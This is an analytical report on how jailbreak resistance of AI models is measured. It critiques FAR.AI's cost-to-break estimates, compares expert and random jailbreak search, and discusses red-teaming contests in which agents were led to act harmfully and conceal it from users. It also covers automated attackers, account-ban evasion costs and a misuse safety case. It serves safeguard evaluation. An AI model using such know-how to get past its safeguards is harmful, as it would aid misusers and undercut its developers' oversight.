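FAR.AI imagines an attacker who tests candidates one at a time in random order. The attacker tries each on a few requests, runs a longer test on those that do well, and stops at the first that passes. The estimated cost is

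cost = c × [K₁ + s(Kstat − K₁)] × (V / Σw) × R.

| Symbol | Meaning | FAR.AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Average price of one attempt, from the tokens used and the API price | Varies by model |
| K₁ | Requests in the short test | 8 |
| s | Average chance that a candidate passes the short test | From the results |
| Kstat | Requests in the long test | 103 |
| V | Number of candidates evaluated | From the test |
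| w | One candidate's chance of passing both tests; Σw is the sum over all candidates | From the results |
| R | Redundancy factor, which is 1 if the working candidates have nothing in common and higher if they overlap | From the results |

The bracketed term is the expected number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets eight attempts, and those that pass the first test get another 95. V/Σw is the expected number of candidates the attacker works through before one passes both tests.

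Suppose an attempt costs two cents, there are 1,000 candidates, the average chance of passing the short test is 10%, the values of w add up to 20, and R is 1.5. The expected number of attempts per candidate is 8 + 0.10 × 95 = 17.5. The attacker works through 1,000/20 = 50 candidates, so the cost is

$0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5 = $26.25.

If the attacker skipped the short test and made 103 attempts with every candidate, the cost would be $154.50, assuming Σw stayed the same. Similarly, FAR.AI estimates that skipping the short test raises the cost for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain from $206 to $954.

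The long test's 103 requests come from a standard calculation. With that many, a tester can set a pass mark that a candidate with a true success rate of 75% reaches at most 5% of the time and one with a true rate of 85% reaches 80% of the time. But FAR.AI's formula sets the pass mark at 75% of the requests, which a candidate with a true rate of 75% would reach about half the time. FAR.AI partly compensates by adjusting the observed success rates before calculating w. It treats a candidate with an observed rate of 50% or less as never working and one with 90% or more as always working, with a sliding scale in between.

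The redundancy factor, R, measures how much the techniques in the working candidates overlap. Suppose two candidates have equal chances of passing, and half of the techniques used in either are used in both. FAR.AI then counts them as 1.33 independent jailbreaks instead of two, so R is 2/1.33, or 1.5. Ten identical candidates would count as one, and R would be 10.

This correction is hard to justify for the attacker FAR.AI describes. If 20 candidates out of 1,000 work and the attacker tries them in random order, the average number of attempts needed to find the first working one is the same whether the 20 are nearly identical or completely different. Overlap does matter to a developer, who can repair one shared weakness more easily than 20 separate ones, and it makes the share of working candidates less certain. But neither effect adds to the effort of finding one jailbreak, so the correction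 makes the weaker models look harder to break than they were.

### The $14,200 ceiling

If no candidate works, Σw is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI sets Σw to about 3.0, the same ln 20 as in the earlier bound on break rates. Finding no success among 1,000 random candidates gives 95% confidence that fewer than three in 1,000 work, so an attacker would have to try at least 334 on average. The entries marked ">$14,200" are therefore censored results, which give only a lower bound on the cost.

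The published formula doesn't reproduce that bound. If no candidate passes the short test, testing 334 candidates takes about 2,670 attempts, and each attempt would have to cost about $5.30 to reach $14,200. Even if every candidate got the full 103 attempts, each attempt would have to cost about $0.41. Both calculations set R to 1 because there are no working candidates to overlap.

Attempts on Grok 4.5 were far cheaper than that. FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on at least 40,000 attempts in its random search, or at most about nine cents each. At nine cents per attempt, the formula gives a bound for Grok 4.5 in the biological domain of about $240 if no candidate passed the short test and about $3,100 if every candidate got the full test. Both figures are well below the $14,200 that FAR.AI reports.

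The bound is also the same for all four models, although their developers charge different prices. It does not change when the attacker skips the short test, although skipping it should make the bound up to 13 times higher. Assuming a single price of about $0.41 for every model and the full test for every candidate would give a bound of about $14,200, but the formula includes neither assumption.

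The underlying evidence is still useful. None of the 1,000 random candidates worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and 63 worked on Grok 4.5, a difference far too large to be chance. But the $14,200 figure deserves little weight, as does the claim that the cost of breaking the models varies by more than a hundredfold. The press release gets that ratio by comparing the ceiling with the $58 average spend, which is a different kind of figure. The ceiling is 69 to 139 times the estimated cost of finding one jailbreak on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain.

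FAR.AI also writes that an attacker "will have to spend" at least this much. But like the earlier bound on hours, this one applies only to the average, so a lucky attacker could succeed much sooner. Because there are over 100 million combinations, a success rate just below three in 1,000 would mean some 300,000 of them work.

### Costs and attacks left out

The dollar figures cover only API charges. They exclude labour and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, collection of techniques, test questions and graders. At $100 an hour, $58 pays for 35 minutes of work, which would not be enough for most people to set up the test, let alone build the tools. FAR.AI acknowledges this and regards the figures as a comparison between models, not as a price for an attacker without its software.

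Measuring effort in API charges also makes the result depend on the developer's prices. If Grok 4.5 cost twice as much per token, its estimated cost to break would double with no change in its safeguards. Effective safeguards can also lower the estimate. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 with no jailbreak, the API blocked every one before the model could write an answer. A blocked attempt like this uses few tokens, so at actual prices it would usually cost the attacker less than one in which the model writes a long refusal.

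The most important omission is adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the prompt after seeing how the model responds. FAR.AI left them out because running them with so many candidates and requests would cost too much, though it expects them to be especially effective against the best-protected models. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to an interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, states that a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. At $100 an hour, four weeks of full-time work would cost $16,000. That is close to the ceiling only by coincidence, since the ceiling doesn't include labour.

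Leaving out adaptive attacks could also change how the models rank. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports on a test of 15 closed models, first with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker adapted. Attackers' success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, it fell from a relatively high rate with single prompts to about 8%, the lowest of any model in the adaptive test.

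For the companies on the leaderboard, however, Cisco's adaptive results are consistent with FAR.AI's. Attack success rates were 11% to 16% for Anthropic's models and nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, compared with 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88% for one setting of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Cisco tested different model versions than FAR.AI did, and it measured success rates, not the cost of a universal jailbreak. Still, its results make it less likely that FAR.AI's main division between stronger and weaker models comes from its choice of attacks.

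### Missed successes and a stricter criterion

FAR.AI checked its graders against human labels for 600 responses. The graders missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. FAR.AI notes that it may therefore have undercounted jailbreaks, which would make the true costs lower.

Grading errors could make the 75% criterion much stricter than it looks. If a candidate actually works on a share *a* of the requests, the graders will on average mark 0.764*a* + 0.023(1 − *a*) of them as successes. For that to reach 75%, *a* has to be about 98%. At these error rates, the criterion is nearly as strict as Anthropic's requirement of ten answers out of ten.

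In the biological domain, the graders missed a third of the real successes and never counted a failure as a success. At that rate, even a perfect jailbreak would score 67% on average and have only about an 8% chance of reaching 54 successes out of 72. This could help explain why no candidate passed in that domain, even on Grok 4.5. It probably isn't the full reason, since ten of the red-teamer's candidates did pass there on the earlier Grok 4.3. The miss rate was estimated from only 60 successes, and it may be lower when a jailbreak is strong and the answers are detailed.

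In FAR.AI's formula, raising the criterion for a jailbreak from 75% to 90% lowers the cost of finding one, because the confirmation test is shorter. Confirming that a candidate exceeds 75% takes 103 requests, while the same calculation for 90% gives only 25. Fewer candidates pass at 90%, which raises the cost, but the formula still treats any with an observed rate of 90% or more as certain to pass, so the shorter test saves more than this adds. The formula therefore counts the cost of confirming a jailbreak as part of the safeguard's strength, although a misuser who started asking questions without confirming it first would avoid most of that cost.

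FAR.AI's reply to such doubts is that the ranking stayed the same when it recalculated the costs with different criteria, test lengths and pass marks. Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at the ceiling. When FAR.AI changed the length of the short test or left it out, the typical cost ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

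The reply is convincing about the order of these four models but less so about the dollar figures, which changed more than sevenfold for Grok 4.5 and more than elevenfold for Gemini 3.1 Pro depending on one choice about how the imagined attacker works. The leaderboard also doesn't separate Claude Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol, because both are at the ceiling at every setting. To compare the best-protected models, FAR.AI would need attacks strong enough to break at least one of them.

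FAR.AI plans to add new models as developers release them and to make the test harder over time. Its July results do not cover GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. They also leave out open models, which, according to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break. FAR.AI plans to give open models their own section once it works out a fair standard for models whose safeguards users can remove.

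## How results depend on who attacks

FAR.AI's cost estimates are for an attacker who picks combinations of techniques at random. An experienced person would choose more carefully and spend less to break the same model. Any figure for attacker effort therefore depends on both the safeguard and the attacker, and a reader can't separate the two from the hours or dollars alone.

### Expert choice against random search

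The *AI Security Leaderboard* provides an unusually well-controlled test of how much expertise matters. A red-teamer wrote its 500 expert-guided candidates using the same pool of techniques as the random search, and FAR.AI tested both sets with the same requests and graders. The red-teamer had to spread the candidates evenly over 23 basic strategies but could choose what to combine with each, and did not tailor any candidate to a particular model or domain.

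| Model | Universal among random candidates | Universal among expert-guided candidates | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | – |

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, an attacker would need to try about 56 random candidates on average to find one that works, but about two from the expert's list. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. The expert relied on a small set of techniques that each raised the success rate, whereas many random candidates included techniques that had no effect or lowered it.

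Expertise saves an attacker little money on models with weak safeguards, where FAR.AI's software is almost a substitute for skill. Random search cost an average of $58 in API charges per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, so expertise could save at most that amount, which is less than many experts would charge for an hour.

FAR.AI also checked whether the expert had found different weaknesses. It took the ten combinations of the two weaker models and the five domains, and compared their average attack success rates under random search and under expert guidance. The Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.93. It is calculated as

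ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items, here ten, and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If the first and second items swapped places, the third and fourth did too, and so on down the list, the correlation would be about 0.94. The two rankings were therefore very similar, and FAR.AI concludes that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively and did not uncover new ones.

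That is probably right for these candidates, but the experiment was very unlikely to show otherwise. The red-teamer could only combine techniques from the pool, so the experiment would have missed any weakness that none of them exploits. A general difference between the two models would also raise the correlation. If every Grok domain ranked above every Gemini domain in both lists, and the order within each model were random, the expected correlation would still be about 0.76.

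Neither the expert's candidates nor the random ones broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert's failure is stronger evidence of robustness, because on Gemini the expert's 500 candidates produced as many universal jailbreaks as about 12,800 random ones would have. Adaptive attacks might still succeed against either model.

### Traits that change the measured effort

Attackers differ in more than their skill at jailbreaking. The table lists eight traits and whether each raises or lowers the estimate.

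| Trait | Effect on measured effort | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking skill | Lowers it | Skill loses value as developers fix familiar weaknesses |
| Subject knowledge | Lowers it | A grader's feedback can replace much of it during a test |
| Knowledge of the defense | Lowers it | Outsiders can learn some of the design from failed attempts |
| Tools | Lower the working hours | Computing costs rise, and someone has to build the tools |
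| Pay | Usually lowers the effort per break, by attracting better attackers | It can also attract beginners, who add hours but few breaks |
| Persistence | Makes a break during the test more likely | Extra hours add little once an attacker has run out of ideas |
| Cooperation | Lowers it when people avoid repeating one another's work | A team's clock time is shorter than its total working time |
| Exposure to bans | Raises it | The increase depends on how easily the attacker can get new accounts |

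Subject knowledge helps an attacker ask the right questions and notice wrong answers. The automated grader in Anthropic's public demonstration allowed even people who knew no chemistry to compete, so the hours attackers spent there are a better guide to how long a chemist would need than to how long a novice would.

Rewards, which need not be cash, affect who takes part as well as how long they work. In a 2025 contest run by Gray Swan, for example, the ten best performers also won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI. A larger prize can lower the effort per break by attracting a few excellent people, or raise it by attracting thousands of beginners whose hours all count towards the total.

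Contests can understate how much attackers cooperate. When only the first winner is paid, participants have a reason to keep their methods secret. Outside contests, people share jailbreaks openly in papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. An attacker who can start from other people's work will need less time than an isolated contestant. But someone planning a serious crime may be reluctant to ask for help.

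Account bans can affect how long an attack takes more than the attacker's skill does. Suppose a skilled attacker needs ten hours and 2,000 blocked requests to find a universal jailbreak, and the provider closes an account after 20 blocks. A tester whose account is exempt from bans will report ten hours. An equally skilled outsider would need 100 accounts, and if each takes half an hour to set up, the same jailbreak would take them 60 hours.

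These traits also tend to occur together. A professional red-teamer is likely to have better tools, better pay and more experience with similar defenses than a hobbyist, so a difference between the two groups can't be attributed to skill alone.

### How success is spread among red-teamers

Gray Swan's contest, which AISI sponsored and helped judge, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents break the rules set for them, for example by leaking private information. These were individual violations, not universal jailbreaks, but the results show how much red-teamers differ.

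Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks in a contest covering 22 models and 44 target behaviours. A later paper on the contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports almost 2,000 participants. Each participant averaged about 900 attempts and 31 breaks.

The leaders were far above that average. Five people tied for first place with 924 unique breaks each, and Gray Swan ranked them by speed. If a unique break means one behaviour on one model, the maximum was 22 × 44, or 968. Their score equals 21 × 44, so these five had probably broken everything available to them. The contest was too easy to separate them by number of breaks, so their scores are lower bounds on their ability.

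The top ten participants, about 0.5% of the total, made 8,955 unique breaks, or at least 14% of all breaks. The other participants averaged at most 27 each. The top ten also won about $53,700, or 31% of the prize money. Part of their advantage may have been skill at the contest itself, since *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes some submissions that satisfied the automated judges without meeting the criteria.

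A follow-up contest provides evidence more relevant to universal jailbreaks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The researchers warn that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results.

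They then looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. In four of these groups, one person had written every attack, and it was a different person each time. The largest group had 63 attacks and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The fifth group came from nine people.

A smaller red team could easily have missed all four of those people. If an organiser had picked 20 of the 464 participants at random, the chance of including at least one of the four would have been about 16%, rising to about 62% with 100 participants. This assumes that nobody else could have found similar attacks, which is too strict, but it shows how much a result can depend on recruitment.

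Results also depend on which models the attacker has already broken. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, never succeeded on Opus 4.5. A red team that has just broken a strong model may therefore report far less time to break a weaker one than it would have if it had attacked the weaker one first.

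Because success is so uneven, the average participant does not represent a capable attacker well. Nasr and colleagues note that most attacks in an open contest may come from beginners or from people who submit the same attack repeatedly, perhaps with a script. Averaging over all participants understates what the best human attackers can do.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than the absolute figures, as long as the same people attack every model. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names, and most models had 130 to 160 attackers. The study found no clear relation between a model's attack success rate and its number of attackers, so the differences between models probably reflect the models themselves. The models also ranked in the same order under FAR.AI's random and expert-guided candidates, although the two sets of candidates had very different success rates.

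No public study seems to compare novices and experts directly by having both groups attack the same safeguard under the same rules and recording each person's time. Anthropic may already have the data for a rough version. Sharma and colleagues report that it asked applicants for the prototype exercise whether they were new to jailbreaking, part-time or hobbyist red-teamers, or full-time bug-bounty hunters, and that a substantial number of those it invited were in the last group. Anthropic could combine these answers with its usage logs to publish the hours and best results for each group.

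### Attackers that are language models

An attacker's ability is easier to control when the attacker is a language model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, drawn from 22 open models as attackers and 29 models as targets. They first removed the attackers' refusal training so that these models would take part. In each pair, the attacker tried four published methods that imitate human red-teamers on 50 requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts per request. The researchers kept the highest success rate among the four methods.

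They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two scores, which they define as

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), with logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both as fractions. The fitted relation, using the median values over most of the targets, is

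logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

When the two models have equal scores, the predicted success rate is 31%. The table shows the relation for a target that scores 80%. The last column is one divided by the success rate, which assumes all requests are equally hard.

| Attacker's score | Gap | Predicted success rate | Runs of up to 25 attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.98 | 7.7% | 13.0 |
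| 70% | −0.54 | 15.2% | 6.6 |
| 80% | 0 | 31.2% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 64.9% | 1.5 |

The target is the same in every row. If the best attacker available to a developer scored 60%, the developer would have found its safeguard more than eight times as hard to break as it would with an attacker that scored 90%. An estimate of effort therefore goes out of date as attacking models improve, even if nobody publishes a new technique and the developer changes nothing. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

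The same relation predicts that attackers of fixed ability, such as unaided humans, will become less successful as targets improve. The researchers assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. Against a target that scores 95%, that person's predicted success rate is about 11%.

This forecast is much less certain than the finding about attackers. The human score is an assumption, and Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people carry what they learn from one exploit to the next. Four early Llama models also resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Like AISI, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance with human attackers. In the follow-up contest, the correlation between capability and attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance.

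Panfilov and colleagues also asked which abilities make a good attacker. Success correlated most strongly with scores in the social-science parts of the exam, which they take to include psychology, health and philosophy, and less strongly with scores in science and technology. They suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion. The evidence is only suggestive, because capable models do well in almost every subject and a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure persuasion. But if human attackers also rely on these skills, a red team of only chemists and programmers could overestimate the effort a more persuasive attacker would need.

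Another of their experiments helps explain when subject knowledge matters. They kept the attacker the same and varied which model judged the target's answers during the attack. With a better judge, the attacker's top-ranked prompt was more likely to work, but the chance that at least one of the 25 attempts succeeded hardly changed. Being able to recognise a good answer therefore matters most to an attacker who can act on only one answer.

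An exam score may also underestimate a model that someone has trained specifically to attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes such a model. In scenarios from the follow-up contest, the model had a higher average success rate than the human red-teamers, though according to the paper this does not make it better than humans in general. The average also doesn't show how the model would compare with the few people who found the most reusable attacks.

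### Why human hours don't cover other kinds of search

According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack succeeded for about $330 against a defense on which over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming had produced only one full success. The attack took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

Hours of human red-teaming can only put an upper bound on the break rate for the kinds of search that people tried. If red-teamers write prompts by hand for 3,000 hours without finding a break, the bound of 0.001 breaks per hour applies only to that kind of work. If nobody ran an automated search, the test puts no bound on how quickly one would succeed.

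Panfilov and colleagues note that automated methods find effective but unnatural-looking inputs that people often miss, while people have discovered strategies that automated methods do not produce on their own. A developer that replaces its human red team with software could therefore overlook weaknesses that a person would find.

There is also no fixed rate for converting human effort into automated effort. Automated attacks often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people do, but Nasr and colleagues point out that these attacks may still take less time or find more breaks. Adding 1,000 hours of human work to 1,000 hours of computer time would give a total with no clear meaning. A developer should report the two separately, along with what each found.

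### What to disclose about the red team

To interpret the hours a red team spent, readers need to know how the organiser recruited its members, how experienced they were, and whether they had attacked the same developer's models before. The report should also describe the members' subject knowledge and what they knew about the defense. If they used special tools, it should state how long the tools took to build and how much they cost to run.

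Test conditions matter as much as who the red-teamers are, so readers need to know the payment rules, what feedback graders gave, whether red-teamers could share ideas, and what happened to accounts that triggered the safeguards. The results should group each person's hours and outcome by experience, and list the broad kinds of search they tried.

Details about individual attackers can add a lot to a reported result. Suppose a developer reports that attackers found two universal jailbreaks in 855 hours. Readers would calculate one per 428 hours. Now suppose the developer adds that 12 people worked separately for up to 80 hours each. Four were experienced. Two of them succeeded, after 25 and 60 hours, and the other two worked the full 80 hours without success. The remaining eight were beginners, who spent 610 hours in total without finding a jailbreak.

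The experienced group broke the defense twice in 245 hours, or about once per 120 hours. For the beginners, the result is only a lower bound of 203 hours per break on average, with 95% confidence. If the developer assumes that its red-teamers are more competent than the people it wants to stop, readers can now check which group fits that assumption. Readers would also want to know whether all 12 red-teamers had accounts exempt from bans and whether any used automated search.

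## From effort to risk: would the cost deter a misuser?

A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break could stop most potential misusers or hardly any, depending on how much longer a novice would need, how long they are willing to work, and how much time the AI model would save them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) says that red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

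*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a way to connect attacker effort to risk. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is for a hypothetical developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a set threshold.

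The misuser in the safety case is a novice who works alone, has little or no relevant experience and has less than $30,000 to spend. A project counts as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, wants developers to be able to set thresholds on measurements of their safeguards, and presents this safety case as one way to do so.

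### The evasion cost curve

The developer first needs a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project. Experts on the threat write requests for each stage, in roughly the proportions a real misuser would need, and hide them from the people who build the safeguards. If the real questions are too dangerous to show to red-teamers, the developer can substitute safer ones but has to show that these are a fair replacement, for example by training the model to refuse them as thoroughly as the real ones.

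Each red-teamer then tries to get as many of the requests answered as possible. They can reword a request, split it up, or combine parts of several responses. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). For each red-teamer, the developer plots an evasion cost curve, which shows the number of requests answered against the time spent evading safeguards.

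The shape of a curve shows what kind of jailbreak the person found. If someone finds a universal jailbreak after seven hours, their curve stays at zero for seven hours and then rises almost vertically. If someone needs a new narrow jailbreak for every request, and each takes an hour, their curve is a straight line that reaches 100 requests after 100 hours. The developer no longer has to decide whether eight answers out of ten count as a break, because the curve includes partial results.

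Account bans would make this test slow and its results erratic, so the developer leaves red-teamers' accounts open, tells them whenever it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. A separate red team works out how much time to add by looking for ways to get new accounts despite identity checks, and experts estimate the effect of methods that would be illegal to try.

The hypothetical developer also updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A misuser with a long project might get only a few useful answers before the next update, while a red-teamer could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon. In the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three answered requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. This comparison is fair only if the developer would notice a misuser's jailbreak as readily as a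 red-teamer's. If the classifiers don't flag a jailbreak and nobody reports it, the developer won't know to fix it.

Finally, the developer combines the individual curves and extrapolates them to produce a probability distribution for the time an attacker needs to get any given number of answers.

### The red team that the argument requires

The argument depends on red-teamers finding the safeguards easier to evade than novices would. Clymer and colleagues therefore require red-teamers to be more competent than novices on average, at least as well resourced, and strongly motivated. The developer they describe hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and also runs a public bounty. Contractors get a flat wage and a bonus for raising the estimated risk, while bounty participants are paid only if they succeed. Contractors should not own shares in the company, because they would then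 profit from letting the model pass.

Red-teamers also get everything a novice could use, including other AI models, a cash budget, and access to social media and black markets. They know at least as much about the safeguards as the public does. They can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real misuser needs particular answers at particular times. They can also submit an answer every five minutes and see its score with no penalty for mistakes, while a novice who followed a wrong answer might lose weeks.

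These advantages make the test cautious, but requiring the red team to be more competent than attackers on average is a weak requirement. Potential attackers far outnumber any red team, and a few may be better than everyone the developer hired. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated, which raises the average but could remove someone with an unusual idea that has not worked yet.

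A developer also can't easily tell whether its red team is good enough. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic says its bounty programme has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025 and pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. But in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's next report, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. A developer that relied on its bounty alone would probably have overestimated the effort needed to find a jailbreak.

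### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model to estimate risk from the evasion cost curves. It compares the harm expected in a year if the AI model is available with the harm expected if it is not.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
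| T | Time a misuser is willing to spend, with probability density f_T(t) | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the AI model | Experts on the threat |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the AI model and no safeguards | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the AI model and its safeguards | Calculated from p_pre and E(r) |
| Q | Harmful requests per unit of time that a novice would make to the unguarded model | Tests of dangerous capabilities |
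| r | Number of requests answered so far | – |
| E(r) | Total time needed to evade safeguards for r requests, which varies from person to person | Red-team test |

The risk without the AI model is

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt,

and the risk with the safeguarded model is

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt.

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. They take each length of time a misuser might be willing to spend, multiply its probability by the chance of success after that long, and add up the results. The uplift is the difference between the two risks:

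U = R_post − R_none.

The published equation for R_none contains p_pre where the definitions require p_none, so the version above uses p_none. With p_pre, the uplift could never be positive, since safeguards only slow a misuser down.

The last equation brings in the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Without safeguards, a misuser reaches request r after time r/Q. Safeguards delay this by E(r) but don't change the chance of success at that point. Suppose a novice uses five answers a day and each one takes an hour of evasion. Fifty answers would take ten days without safeguards. The 50 hours of evasion add 6.25 eight-hour days, for a total of 16.25 days.

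### A worked example

In an invented example, a project needs 100 answers, which takes 20 eight-hour working days at five answers a day. Everyone who gets all 100 answers succeeds, and nobody else does. The time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 working days, so the share willing to work for at least t days is e^(−t/30).

| Safeguards | Time spent on evasion | Total time | Share willing to finish |
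|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20 days | 51% |
| A universal jailbreak costs 7 hours, once | 0.9 days | 20.9 days | 50% |
| Each answer costs 1 hour | 12.5 days | 32.5 days | 34% |
| A universal jailbreak costs 3,000 hours, and each misuser must find it alone | 375 days | 395 days | About 2 in a million |

Increasing the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak from ten minutes to seven hours is a large improvement in a test, but it barely matters to someone planning to work for a month. A safeguard that takes at most an hour to break deters far more people than one that takes seven hours to break once, provided they have to break it again for every answer. Developers therefore have good reason to make jailbreaks stop working soon after their first use, as well as to make the first one hard to find.

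The calculation can also give the evasion time needed for a target reduction in risk. With this distribution of willingness, evasion that takes E days multiplies the share who finish by e^(−E/30). Evasion has to take about 166 hours in total to halve that share, and about 553 hours to cut it by 90%. Changing the number of attempts or the damage from each would not affect these percentages, so a developer can estimate how much its safeguards reduce the risk even if it has little idea how large the original risk was.

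But once a jailbreak takes more time than the AI model saves, making it take even longer has no further benefit. Suppose the same project takes 120 working days without AI, which 1.8% of misusers would be willing to spend. A jailbreak that takes more than the 100 days (800 hours) the model saves leaves them worse off than working without it. In the 3,000-hour case, the equations then give a negative uplift, because Clymer and colleagues assume that misusers keep trying to evade the safeguards however long it takes. Some might, but a sensible misuser would give up on the chatbot and work without it, so the uplift would be about zero.

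The figure of two in a million is also far more fragile than the other three. It assumes that every misuser needs exactly 3,000 hours. If 3,000 hours is only the average and the break rate is constant, some people will find a jailbreak early. The share who finish is then

0.513 × 1/(1 + 375/30) ≈ 3.8%,

which is about 20,000 times as many. A learning phase at the start, with no chance of success, would lower this share, but even 30 days of learning would leave 1.4%. Clymer and colleagues allow for such variation by treating E(r) as a random variable. A developer that used only the average from its red-team test would miss it.

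Unusually determined people have a similar effect. If 1% of misusers would work for 1,000 days on average instead of 30, about 0.7% of all misusers would finish even if a jailbreak always took 3,000 hours. Almost the whole result depends on the size of this small group, which experts would have to estimate from very few historical cases.

The shape of the distribution also matters when less effort is required. If everyone gave up after exactly 30 days, the seven-hour jailbreak would deter nobody, but having to spend an hour on each answer would stop everyone.

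### When someone else publishes the jailbreak

Misusers have to spend 3,000 hours only if nobody shares a jailbreak with them. Once someone publishes one, they need only enough time to find the post. If that takes an hour, the share willing to finish returns to 51%.

Even a small chance that someone publishes a universal jailbreak can account for nearly all the risk. Suppose 20 people attempt the project each year, and there is a 5% chance that a universal jailbreak is public from the start of the year and the developer doesn't fix it. If everyone has to search alone, the expected number of successes is about 0.00004 a year. The chance of publication adds 0.05 × 20 × 0.51, or about 0.5, where 0.51 is each person's chance of success with the public jailbreak. This average is a poor guide to any single year, because in 19 years out of 20 almost certainly nobody succeeds, and in the other about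 ten people do.

The main problem with assuming that attempts are independent is that people can share jailbreaks. The formula for expected harm still works when attempts are linked, but only if p_post includes the chance that someone shares a jailbreak. Red-teamers who work in isolation before release cannot measure that chance.

Clymer and colleagues respond by continuing the test as long as the model is available. Their red-teamers search the internet and black markets as a misuser would, so a published jailbreak should soon appear in the evasion cost curves. The developer also pays for reported jailbreaks and buys them on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might spend.

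A high bounty can make private sales risky for the seller too. Suppose someone offers a jailbreak to ten buyers at $5,000 each, to make more than Anthropic's maximum bounty of $45,000. Any buyer could report it and claim the bounty, and Anthropic could then fix the weakness. Anthropic relies on this argument when it judges such sales an unlikely route to a weapon. The argument doesn't cover people who publish a jailbreak for free.

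### A sudden failure and a month to respond

If continuous testing shows that the risk is about to exceed the threshold, the hypothetical developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless.

The simulation starts attempts at random times. Each misuser progresses along the slower curve, p_post, until the jailbreak appears. The simulation then moves them to the point on the faster curve, p_pre, that has the same chance of success, and they continue from there. In the worked example, a misuser who needs an hour for each answer has 40 answers after 13 days. Getting those 40 would have taken eight days without safeguards. If the jailbreak appears at that point, the other 60 answers take 12 more days instead of 19.5.

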